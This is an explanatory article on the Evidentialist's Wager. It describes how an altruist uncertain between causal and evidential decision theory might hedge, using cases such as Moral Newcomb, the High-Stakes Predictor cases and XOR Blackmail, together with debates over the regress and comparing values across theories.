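# The Evidentialist's Wager: choosing between causal and evidential decision theory when many agents decide alike

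## The two decision theories and the argument in outline

The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that gives the best expected outcome on the assumption that one performs it. The two can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something good but does not cause it, and most specialists then side with CDT. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that even an altruist who favors CDT, but is not certain of it, should mostly act on EDT.

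### A cure in two boxes

Their main example is Moral Newcomb, a charitable version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds either ten doses or none. She can take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago a predictor forecast her choice. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, she put ten doses in it; if she expected the agent to take both, she left it empty. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Each dose saves a life, so the outcomes in lives saved are these:

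| | Box B holds ten doses | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The causal reasoning compares the two choices within each column. The doses are already either in box B or not, and nothing the agent does will change that. If they are there, two-boxing saves eleven people and one-boxing saves ten. If they are not, two-boxing saves one person and one-boxing saves nobody. Either way, she saves one more person by taking both boxes.

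The evidential reasoning starts from what she would learn from each choice. If she takes only box B, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so the box contains ten doses. If she takes both boxes, box B is almost certainly empty.

Both theories tell an agent to maximise expected value, and they differ only in the probability that goes into the sum. Let O₁, O₂ and so on be the possible outcomes, V the value of an outcome, and P the agent's probabilities. The evidential expected value (EEV) of an act A uses the conditional probability of each outcome given A:

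EEV(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × V(Oᵢ)

The causal expected value (CEV) uses the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do A, then Oᵢ would occur", which MacAskill and colleagues write with an arrow:

CEV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) × V(Oᵢ)

For Moral Newcomb the evidential sums are:

EEV(one-box) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives

EEV(two-box) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

The causal sums need one more number, the agent's probability q that box B is full. Since her choice does not affect the contents, q is the same in both lines:

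CEV(one-box) = 10q

CEV(two-box) = 10q + 1

Whatever q is, CDT assigns two-boxing an expected value one life higher than one-boxing. The *stakes* of a choice for a decision theory are the difference between the expected values it assigns to the two options. So the stakes in Moral Newcomb are 8.8 lives for EDT, in favour of one-boxing, and 1 life for CDT, in favour of two-boxing.

The figure of 8.8 depends on the predictor's reliability. If she is right with probability r, the evidential stakes are 20r − 11, which is zero at 55% reliability and 9 at 100%. The two theories therefore disagree whenever she is more than 55% reliable, though little is at stake for EDT just above that threshold. The causal stakes do not depend on r.

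Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to answer. The causalist imagines a friend who can see inside box B and wants as many people as possible to live. Whatever the friend sees, she hopes the agent will take both boxes, and it seems perverse to act against the wishes of a well-meaning, better-informed friend. The evidentialist points to the results. A hundred one-boxers would save about 990 people between them and a hundred two-boxers about 110, and everyone can work this out beforehand. Philosophers call this argument "Why ain'cha rich?". Causalists usually reply that the predictor rewards people who choose badly, so the two-boxers' poor results show only that they faced worse boxes. Neither side has much new to offer the other, and the wager starts from their disagreement without depending on a resolution.

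### How a choice can be evidence about strangers

So far only one agent is choosing. The wager depends on adding others whom she can never meet or influence.

Suppose two copies of one person, with the same memories and habits of thought, are in sealed rooms on different planets. Each faces her own Moral Newcomb problem with her own predictor, and no signal passes between the rooms. The first copy still has good reason to think that the second is weighing the same considerations and will make the same choice. Her choice does not cause the other's, but each choice is evidence about the other because both come from the same way of reasoning.

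Identical copies are a vivid example, but correlation comes in degrees. A *correlated agent* is one whose choice is more probable, given what the decision-maker knows, if the decision-maker makes the same choice. The correlation therefore depends on the decision-maker's knowledge. If she already understood perfectly how she and her counterpart reason, she might learn nothing more from her own choice, and the correlation would vanish for her. Real people understand themselves less well, and often find out what they think about a hard problem only by deciding it.

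To see how correlation changes the stakes, suppose the first copy thinks the second is 90% likely to one-box if the first does, and 10% likely if the first two-boxes. A one-boxer on the second planet saves 9.9 lives in expectation and a two-boxer saves 1.1. If the first copy one-boxes, the expected number of lives saved on the second planet is therefore 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 1.1, or 9.02. If she two-boxes, it is 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 1.1, or 1.98. EDT adds the difference, 7.04 lives, to the 8.8 at stake on the first copy's own planet, for a total of 15.84. CDT adds nothing, because the first copy's choice has no effect on what the second does. The expected number of lives saved on the second planet is then the same for both options, and the causal stakes remain at one life however many copies there are.

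The same reasoning is familiar from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some decision theorists think a player who faces a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because this makes it more likely that the opponent will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) combines it with the claim from physics that the universe may be very large, or one of many. If so, there could be many similar reasoners far out of reach.

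This argument matters only to an agent who values lives wherever they are. If the boxes held money for her own use, someone who cared only about herself would place no value on the news that a stranger on another planet had probably become rich, so the extra term would be zero even under EDT. An altruist who cared only about her own town would also have no reason to count the second planet. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this subject, lists concern for what happens elsewhere as a requirement for cooperation of Oesterheld's kind. Most versions of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, meet this requirement because they give no weight to distance.

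### Three premises and a conclusion

With these pieces in place, the argument of MacAskill and colleagues is short:

1. Intelligent and well-informed people still disagree about CDT and EDT. An agent should therefore give EDT at least some credence, even if she finds CDT far more plausible.
2. The universe is probably very big, and many agents in it resemble her and face similar decisions. Her choice is evidence about theirs. This raises the stakes for EDT and leaves the stakes for CDT as they were.
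3. An agent who is uncertain between theories should hedge. If much more is at stake on one theory than on the other, and her credences in the two are not very different, she should choose the option that does best on the high-stakes theory.

So she should take one box in Moral Newcomb. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that an altruist has no reason to treat this case differently from other problems in which the theories disagree. Across a wide range of decisions, she should therefore typically act in line with EDT, even if she has significantly higher credence in CDT than in EDT.

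The third premise can be illustrated with an agent who weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it, which is p for EDT and 1 − p for CDT. With no correlated agents, one-boxing wins when p × 8.8 is greater than (1 − p) × 1, or when p is above about 10.2%. The single copy on the other planet, with the correlation assumed above, lowers this threshold to about 5.9%. More copies lower it further, and the argument needs enough of them to bring it below her actual credence in EDT.

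The third premise of "The Evidentialist's Wager" covers credences that "aren't very different", which doesn't quite fit the paper's own worked example, where EDT gets 1% and CDT 99%. A modest preference for hedging would not justify following EDT at those credences. That takes something close to the weighting rule just used, in which high enough stakes can always outweigh a low credence, and a reader might accept the mild principle but reject the strong one. "The Evidentialist's Wager" gives arguments for hedging but leaves open whether one ought to hedge at all. It ultimately defends a conditional: if one should hedge, one should generally do what is best by EDT.

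The second premise is partly empirical and could be false. There might be few similar agents, or the correlations might be too weak to matter. The similar agents might also want the opposite of what she wants, in which case she would lose when they succeed, and the evidential stakes could shrink. MacAskill and colleagues think this unlikely, but the abstract's statement that correlated agents "increase" the stakes for EDT holds only if the agents' goals are not opposed in this way. Without that assumption, correlated agents can still change the evidential stakes but not the causal ones.

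Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, can also take EDT's place as the high-stakes theory in the wager. Under FDT, an agent chooses as though she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. In the example of the two copies, she would be settling both choices at once. The wager requires only that EDT sometimes conflicts with CDT and that, in some of those conflicts, it is sensitive to correlations that are not causal. FDT meets both conditions, so MacAskill and colleagues extend the conclusion to an altruist who is uncertain between CDT and FDT. The size of the effect may well differ, though, because a merely statistical resemblance between two people can count under EDT, while under FDT their choices must depend on the same procedure. Fewer distant strangers are likely to meet that condition.

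### How philosophers divide

The first premise rests on expert disagreement. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* cover 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020, of whom 1,071 answered the question on Newcomb's problem. The other 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. Of those who answered, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) PhilPapers warns against comparing the 2020 figures with those of its 2009 survey, which drew on a different population.

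Specialists are less divided. Among the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Someone who defers to specialists will therefore have a lower credence in EDT than the general figures suggest, but not a negligible one.

Choosing one box does not necessarily mean accepting EDT, however, since followers of FDT also take one box. A person who thinks CDT is probably right might also take one box to be safe, because of the payoffs. In the standard version of the problem, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque one holds $1,000,000 or nothing, so one-boxing loses $1,000 by CDT's calculation, while two-boxing loses far more by EDT's. Shulman, in *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, raised this worry about a 2012 survey of readers of the website Less Wrong, in which 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two. He ran a poll to find out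 how much of the disagreement was about theory and how much came from the unequal payoffs.

So the surveys probably overstate the support for EDT, by an unknown amount. This is a limited problem for the wager, because the argument is meant to work at credences far below 21%. A causalist who believes she has a decisive argument may still ask why a headcount should change her credence at all. But to resist the wager, she would have to be very nearly certain of CDT, even though able colleagues have heard the same argument and remain unconvinced.

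### Where the argument came from

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick observed that people's verdicts on Newcomb's problem shift with the size of the payoffs. He concluded that causal and evidential considerations both have real force, and proposed giving each a weight. MacAskill instead treated the weights as credences, or degrees of belief about which theory is true. He sketched this approach as a doctoral student in the Less Wrong post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, and published it in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016).

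The 2016 paper offers its approach as a source of new arguments for CDT, which is odd given what came later. The earlier sketch shows one of these arguments. A small credence in EDT, combined with high stakes, is enough to explain why people are willing to one-box when the opaque box might hold a fortune. That willingness had seemed to support EDT, but on this explanation it is poor evidence that EDT is true. This doesn't contradict the wager, which is about how to act and is compatible with EDT probably being false. If anything, the 2016 paper supports the wager, since it describes people who doubt EDT but reasonably follow it when the stakes are high enough.

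The idea of appealing to a large universe came from work on superrationality. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlined three wagers for the hypothesis that superrational cooperation across the multiverse has consequences for what people should do. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In ECL, an agent serves the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere serve her own. The Evidentialist's Wager requires only that similar agents do good when she does, without any exchange of favours between agents with different values.

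"The Evidentialist's Wager" first appeared as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019), and two years later in the *Journal of Philosophy*. According to its closing note, MacAskill came up with the central argument, Vallinder developed it and led the writing, and Caspar Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein had each found the same argument independently.

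## Deciding whether to hedge between decision theories

The wager's third premise is that an agent who is uncertain between decision theories should hedge. There are two simpler views. On the first, she should do whatever the correct theory recommends, even if she can't tell which theory is correct. On the second, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, she should act on the theory in which she has most credence and ignore the rest. Unlike both, hedging takes into account how much is at stake on each theory as well as her credence in it.

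MacAskill and colleagues take their example of a hedging rule from MacAskill's earlier work. An agent who follows it chooses the option with the highest *meta expected value* (MEV), which is the option's value according to each theory, weighted by her credence in that theory and summed. With credence p in EDT and 1 − p in CDT:

MEV(A) = p × EEV(A) + (1 − p) × CEV(A)

Suppose an agent facing Moral Newcomb has 20% credence in EDT and thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty. Then:

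MEV(one-box) = 0.2 × 9.9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.98 lives

MEV(two-box) = 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.02 lives

So she should take one box, although she is 80% confident in CDT and My Favourite Theory would have her take both. Her guess about box B again doesn't affect the comparison. The calculation assumes that the two theories measure value on one scale, which needs a separate argument. An agent can also hedge without this formula, perhaps by using a more cautious rule that might let the less credible theory prevail only when its stakes are, say, a hundred times greater.

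### Cases where only one theory has anything at stake

The argument from dominance uses two variants of Newcomb's problem, each with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. In Almost Equal Amounts, box A holds $980,000 and box B holds either $1 million or nothing, depending on the prediction as before. The two options have the same evidential expected value:

EEV(box B only) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

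EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × $980,000 + 0.01 × $1,980,000 = $990,000

Under CDT, the agent does $980,000 better by taking both boxes than by leaving box A behind. Suppose she has 90% credence in EDT. She loses nothing under EDT by taking both boxes, so it seems clear that she should take both.

Empty Box reverses the roles by leaving box A empty and keeping box B as before. Taking the empty box as well makes no causal difference, so CDT ranks the options equally, while the evidential expected values are $990,000 for taking only box B and $10,000 for taking both. An agent with 90% credence in CDT should apparently take only box B.

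Neither theory alone supports both judgements, because EDT permits either choice in the first case and CDT permits either choice in the second. MacAskill and colleagues infer that, in some sense of "ought", what an agent ought to do must depend on every theory in which the agent has credence.

As they acknowledge, this falls short of hedging, because the agent gives up nothing that her preferred theory values in either case. Someone who always followed her favourite theory, and consulted the runner-up only to break ties, would make the right choice in both cases without hedging. Almost Equal Amounts also depends on the predictor's reliability being exactly 99%, since the evidential values are equal only at that level. At 98%, two-boxing comes out ahead by $20,000, so a committed evidentialist who slightly distrusted the predictor would reach both verdicts with no uncertainty about decision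 theory.

### Cases where the stakes are lopsided

The second argument rests on two cases that MacAskill devised. In High-Stakes Predictor I, an opaque box holds either a million doses of the cure or nothing, and a transparent box holds a stick of gum. In High-Stakes Predictor II, the opaque box holds either a million doses and a stick of gum or nothing, and the transparent box holds a million doses. The choice and the predictor's rule are the same as in Moral Newcomb, with the opaque box in place of box B. The table shows the stakes in all four cases, assuming the predictor in the High-Stakes cases never errs.

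| Case | Stakes for EDT | Stakes for CDT | Intuitive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost Equal Amounts | None | $980,000, for two boxes | Two boxes |
| Empty Box | $980,000, for one box | None | One box |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | A million lives (less a stick of gum), for one box | A stick of gum, for two boxes | One box |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | A stick of gum, for one box | A million lives, for two boxes | Two boxes |

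In both High-Stakes cases, EDT favours one box and CDT favours two, and the intuitive choice is the one favoured by the theory with more at stake. My Favourite Theory can't match both intuitions, because it gives the same answer in both cases whichever theory the agent finds more likely. An agent with 51% credence in CDT would have to take the gum in High-Stakes Predictor I, even though she thinks it nearly as likely as not that a million lives count against taking it. This is why MacAskill and colleagues treat sensitivity to stakes, unlike dominance, as support for hedging itself.

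The case for hedging is weak where it relies on High-Stakes Predictor II. When MacAskill presented this case in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, he wrote that anyone who one-boxed had made the wrong decision. A commenter replied that ordinary doubt about the predictor would explain this verdict. The arithmetic supports this reply. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, two-boxing has the higher *evidential* expected value, by about 20,000 lives, because the 1% chance of getting both sets of doses outweighs the gum. If a stick of gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT favours one box only when the predictor errs less than about once in two trillion predictions. Few readers can imagine being that sure of anything, so an evidentialist might share both intuitions without hedging.

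Replacing the gum with 30,000 extra doses repairs the case. With a 99% reliable predictor, the opaque box alone is then worth 1,019,700 lives under EDT and both boxes are worth 1,010,300, so EDT favours one box by 9,400 lives. CDT favours two by a million, so a hedger with even credences should still take both. The repaired case is a fairer test, but it is less vivid, and intuitions about it are probably weaker.

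MacAskill and colleagues mention a study they ran with other coauthors, in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They give no reference, sample size or effect size. The result is consistent with hedging, but also with subjects going for the larger sum without holding any view about decision theory. Even if people do hedge, it doesn't follow that they should, unless their intuitions are evidence of how one should decide. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that philosophers already use such intuitions to judge decision theories.

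Hedging might also explain why most philosophers agree with CDT in one older case but not in another. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Most philosophers think a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, as CDT recommends. In the Psychopath Button, a man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without them and is confident that he isn't one, but only a psychopath would press it. Most philosophers think he should not press it, and here CDT seems to give the wrong answer. MacAskill argues that uncertainty about decision theory makes sense of both reactions. The explanation works easily for the button, because the man's own life is at stake according to EDT and only a modest improvement is at stake according to CDT. For the lesion it depends on the numbers, because the stakes are cancer according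 to EDT and the pleasure of smoking according to CDT. A hedger will smoke only if her credence in EDT is low enough or the correlation is weak enough.

### Paying for the answer

In the third argument, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000. According to the blurb, our descendants have found the correct decision theory, with arguments that convince everyone, and the book applies it to Moral Newcomb. An agent about to choose between the boxes can read the book for $5. She knows she will forget it right after deciding, so she can use it only for this choice.

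Whichever theory is correct, the best plan is to choose at once without buying the book and keep the $5, taking one box if EDT is correct and both if CDT is. So if an agent ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, she ought not to buy the book. MacAskill and colleagues find this conclusion deeply counterintuitive. For a hedger with 20% credence in EDT, however, the book is worth 0.8 lives. Without it she takes one box, and she thinks it 80% likely that the book would show this to be a mistake and gain her one more life by CDT's reckoning.

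MacAskill and colleagues say that this argument, like the one from dominance, supports only the claim that there is some "ought" that takes uncertainty into account. They may be claiming too little. Buying the book is never the best option according to the true theory. It can be reasonable only if a small, certain loss is worth accepting to avoid a large possible one, which requires comparing the stakes. My Favourite Theory also rules out the purchase, whichever theory the agent finds most credible. Still, someone could buy the book for this reason and deny that the less credible theory should ever prevail without the book.

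MacAskill and colleagues draw on the parallel debate about moral uncertainty to get from the weaker claim to hedging. Most people in that debate who accept an "ought" of this kind but resist hedging do so because they doubt that anyone can compare values across moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are much easier between EDT and CDT.

### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

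An agent who is unsure about first-order decision theories such as EDT and CDT, and wants to hedge between them, needs a second-order theory for deciding how to act under that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues name meta causal and meta evidential decision theory as candidates. But the agent should presumably be uncertain about these too, so she would need a third-order theory, and so on without end.

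The regress is a problem because at least one second-order theory worth considering, My Favourite Theory, does not endorse hedging. It has defenders in the literature on moral uncertainty, so an agent can hardly give it zero credence. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of their argument that it has some solution. Nozick's proposal avoids the problem because his weights are not degrees of belief, as a commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* noted, but he then needs some other way to set them.

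A serious problem with My Favourite Theory is that its advice depends on how one counts theories. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) distinguishes nine versions of CDT, which all favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem but disagree elsewhere, and he regards EDT as a single theory. Suppose an agent has 30% credence in EDT and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven versions of CDT. EDT is then her favourite theory, so she must take one box although she is 70% confident that this is wrong. If she counts the seven versions as one theory, she must take both boxes. My Favourite Option, a related rule described in Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress*, avoids this problem by choosing the option she thinks most likely to be right. But it too ignores stakes, so an agent with 51% credence in CDT would still take the gum.

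The regress might end if the higher-order theories eventually converge. Suppose an option is worth 10 on one first-order theory and 0 on another. The agent is unsure whether to use a neutral second-order rule, which averages the two figures, or a cautious one, which gives 60% of the weight to the lower figure. The option scores 5 under the neutral rule and 4 under the cautious one. If she faces the same uncertainty one level up, she applies both rules to those scores and gets 4.5 and 4.4. Another level up, she gets 4.45 and 4.44. The scores approach 4.44… as the gap between them shrinks tenfold at each step.

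The economist Philip Trammell proved a general result of this kind, which Tarsney discusses. It requires the agent to have credence in only finitely many theories at each level. Each theory must score every option on a shared numerical scale and be "compromising", meaning that its score for an option falls strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Even then, without further assumptions, the theories may agree only at levels beyond all the finite ones. My Favourite Theory is not compromising, since it adopts one theory's score outright, so the result does not cover an agent who takes that rule seriously. Requiring theories to be compromising also comes close to assuming what the wager needs, because a compromising rule already lets every lower-level theory influence the score.

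Andrew Sepielli suggests that people can act on a rule they would doubt on reflection, as long as they aren't consciously doubting it at the time. He concedes that this explains how people manage to act but not why they would be justified.

Tarsney argues that at least one norm must apply to people whether or not they believe it. Otherwise an ideal reasoner who was uncertain at every level could never rationally do anything. He selects the *enkratic principle*, which requires agents to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. To make this precise, he takes it to mean that they should maximise the expected strength of their reasons. An agent who doubts the principle is still bound by it, so she never needs a third-order theory.

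Tarsney uses a case from Abelard Podgorski to argue against stopping one level lower and holding that the correct moral theory binds everyone, whatever they believe. An agent divides her credence equally between two moral theories. She can choose a safe option, worth 0 on both, or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. These outcomes are worth 1 and −2 on the first theory, and −2 and 1 on the second. The gamble's expected value is therefore −0.5 on either theory, so she should choose the safe option. But suppose she also knows that the gamble will produce the first outcome exactly if the first theory is true. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, yet according to the correct theory, whichever it is, she should still choose the safe option, which she knows is worse.

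### Which "ought" the hedger means

Tarsney's solution may not help the wager. Writers on moral uncertainty often say that the correct moral theory determines what a person morally ought to do, while a rule for handling moral uncertainty determines what she rationally ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this distinction seems unavailable here, because EDT and CDT are already theories of what an agent rationally ought to do. If CDT is correct, she rationally ought to take both boxes, and it's unclear in what other sense she ought to take one.

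"The Evidentialist's Wager" suggests a partial solution. One could combine utilitarianism with each decision theory and treat evidential and causal utilitarianism as rival moral theories. Uncertainty between them would then be moral uncertainty, and the usual distinction would apply. This works for the altruist to whom the wager is addressed, but it won't cover every conflict between EDT and CDT, because a gambler in the ordinary Newcomb problem who only wants the money isn't weighing moral theories.

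On Tarsney's account, what an agent rationally ought to do can depend on her beliefs about morality and other sources of reasons, but not on her beliefs about rationality. He doesn't discuss EDT and CDT, but if they are theories of rationality, his principle both stops the regress and rules out hedging between them. Recasting them as moral theories might avoid this problem, but they fit that category poorly. Tarsney classes a norm as subjective if it depends only on the agent's state of mind, and his principle doesn't consider beliefs about subjective norms. Evidential expected value depends on the agent's probabilities and changes when she learns more about herself. A defender of the wager who wants to use Tarsney's answer to the regress would have to show that evidential utilitarianism is nevertheless a view about what reasons there are.

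### XOR Blackmail and the case for zero credence

Hedging matters only if the agent gives EDT some credence. If that credence, p, is zero, meta expected value equals causal expected value, and no evidential stakes can change the decision. Some critics think p should be zero because EDT gives a plainly wrong answer in at least one case. In *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, the Less Wrong contributor Heighn proposes XOR Blackmail as perhaps the clearest counterexample.

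An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. ("XOR", short for "exclusive or", means exactly one of two.) She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

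Given that she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound and refusing is proof that it has termites. If the predictor never errs, the evidential expected value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. The causal reasoning is that the termites are either there or not, and $1,000 won't remove them. The case against paying looks even stronger when one considers everything that could have happened:

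| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Willingness to pay determines whether an agent gets the letter when the house has termites or when it doesn't, but it doesn't make termites less likely. If 1% of houses have termites, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average and agents who would refuse lose $10,000. An evidentialist can reply that the agent already has the letter, and that among people who have received it, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. So each side can claim to end up richer, depending on whether one averages over all agents or only over those who received the letter.

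Weatherson argues that such comparisons show little in general, because for almost any two decision theories there are cases where one does better on average and cases where the other does. He constructs a game in which EDT does worse than Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT. A player sees a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "Up" pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if he doesn't, while "Down" pays nothing. After tails, "Up" pays 28 if he guesses correctly and 40 if he doesn't, while "Down" pays 44 if he guesses correctly and nothing if he doesn't.

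Every theory recommends "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which pays a nearly certain 44. But the evidentialist's choice then reveals to the demon how the coin landed, so she collects 40 or 44, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory announces "Up" either way, so the demon cannot tell how the coin landed. Her average is 127, the mean of 40, 400, 40 and 28. Weatherson presents this as an objection to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, not as a refutation of EDT. He thinks evidentialists cannot coherently use that argument. Losing it removes one of the main supports for one-boxing, so it may lower an agent's credence in EDT even as it weakens the objection from XOR Blackmail. He also leaves open whether theories that judge whole policies, such as FDT, may use arguments of this kind.

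Giving EDT zero credence would require certainty, not just a strong intuition, that paying the blackmailer is wrong, and certainty that no defence of EDT could succeed. Tarsney doubts that anyone is entitled to such certainty about basic normative principles, where there is much less evidence than in the physical sciences. CDT also makes counterintuitive recommendations, such as taking the gum in High-Stakes Predictor I and pressing the Psychopath Button, so an agent who gave zero credence to every theory with such implications might have no theory left.

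XOR Blackmail can reduce credence in EDT considerably. If an agent's credence in EDT falls from 20% to 2%, meta expected value favours taking both boxes in an isolated Moral Newcomb problem. To reverse that, more than 49 lives would have to be at stake under EDT, against one under CDT. But some of the lost credence should probably go to FDT rather than CDT, because an agent following FDT would refuse to pay the blackmailer and still take only one box.

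## Putting both theories' stakes on one scale

A hedger must be able to compare how much is at stake under each decision theory. In Moral Newcomb, the stakes were 8.8 lives for EDT and one life for CDT. Both figures count lives, but comparing them directly assumes that a life has the same weight under each theory. If a life under CDT weighed as much as twenty lives under EDT, CDT would have more at stake, and the agent would need about 69% credence in EDT before taking one box. Defending the wager requires a reason to reject exchange rates like this.

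### Why rival moral theories lack a common unit

The same difficulty is familiar from the debate about moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with the footbridge case, in which pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five people. Suppose an agent divides her credence evenly between a consequentialist theory, which favours pushing him, and a deontological theory, which forbids it. To hedge, she must know whether letting five die is worse according to the first theory than killing one is according to the second, but neither theory provides a way to make that comparison.

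Hedden explains in *Does MITE Make Right?* that a ranking of outcomes and gambles fixes a value function only up to a choice of unit and zero point. If a function V represents the ranking, so does aV + b for any positive number a and any number b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. We can therefore say that one difference in value is twice as large as another within a single theory, but we can't compare differences between theories unless something links their units.

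*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) distinguishes two problems. The Reference Problem arises when "the moral worth of an act" means quite different things in different moral theories. The Scale Problem remains even when the meaning is the same, because each theory has many equivalent numerical representations and nothing in the theories determines which ones to pair. EDT and CDT clearly avoid the Reference Problem, since both evaluate acts by the value of their possible outcomes. It is less clear whether they also avoid the Scale Problem.

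### One value function for both theories

MacAskill and colleagues propose using the same value function for EDT and CDT (V_EDT = V_CDT). A decision theory specifies how an agent should act given her values and beliefs, not what she should value. With a shared value function, an act's evidential and causal expected values differ only if the theories assign different probabilities to some outcome. If the theories used separate units, these values could differ even if the theories treated everything relevant to the act the same way.

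The altruist in the wager gets her values from outside decision theory. Suppose she is certain of an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and accepts no moral constraints on how she may pursue the best outcome. She is unsure only how to use information about causes and correlations. The axiology then supplies V for both theories' calculations. If she is also unsure which axiology is right, she can choose one function that reflects this uncertainty, such as a weighted average, and use it for both. Forming that average may require difficult comparisons between moral theories, but she would need those even if she were certain about decision theory.

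For agents with no such external source of values, MacAskill and colleagues use a representation theorem to construct the value function from preferences. Such a theorem states the conditions a person's preferences must meet for her to be described as maximising expected value. Her values can then be inferred from her preferences. For example, if a woman who meets the conditions is indifferent between $40 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, then $40 must lie halfway in value between nothing and $100 for her.

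Evidentialists and causalists have different preferences between acts, so a theorem used to compare their stakes must cover both. Joyce (1999) proved one in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. It starts from what an agent finds probable and what she prefers under different suppositions. She might, for example, prefer a walk, supposing that it is sunny, to reading indoors, supposing that it rains. EDT and CDT correspond to different ways of supposing. An evidentialist treats a supposed act as news, which can change her opinion of what is in box B, while a causalist considers only what the act would bring about.

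In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000), Joyce shows that one formula covers both theories. Each theory evaluates an act by adding up the values of all fully described possible worlds, with each value weighted by the world's probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. The worlds have the same values in both theories. The theories use different kinds of supposition, and Joyce calls this difference "the sole source of their disagreement".

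Joyce's framework extends Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, in which preferences alone don't fix the relative sizes of gains and losses. For example, the same preferences can fit either a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing 0.5, or even chances of gaining or losing 1. Joyce removes this ambiguity by also using the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. This matters for the wager because an agent can't compare stakes if the ratios between her values are undetermined.

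Nobody can have the preferences of an evidentialist and a causalist at once, so the theorem can't be used to derive both value functions from one person's actual preferences. But preferences on a single supposition are enough to construct a value function. MacAskill and colleagues therefore choose a supposition on which the two theories agree, a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't". Supposing a tautology adds no information and changes nothing, so both ways of supposing leave the agent's probabilities unchanged. The only exception they identify is a possibility to which she gives zero probability, but which she thinks might come about if something else were the case.

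This construction lets the theories share a value function but doesn't require them to. The theorem leaves the unit free, so someone could use V for EDT and 20V for CDT without misdescribing any preference. The earlier point that changing decision theories doesn't change one's values rules this out. Even if that point failed, the wager could still work with a fixed ratio other than one to one. If the ratio were twenty to one against EDT, the evidential stakes would have to be twenty times as large, and with infinitely many correlated agents no finite ratio would matter.

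### The complaint that the scale stacks the deck

With the shared scale, an agent who hedges will usually do what EDT recommends. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that this shows the scale is biased, and they compare it with a known problem about two versions of utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. One seemingly natural way to put them on one scale is to make them agree about worlds with only one inhabitant. In a world of n people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare is then n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view.

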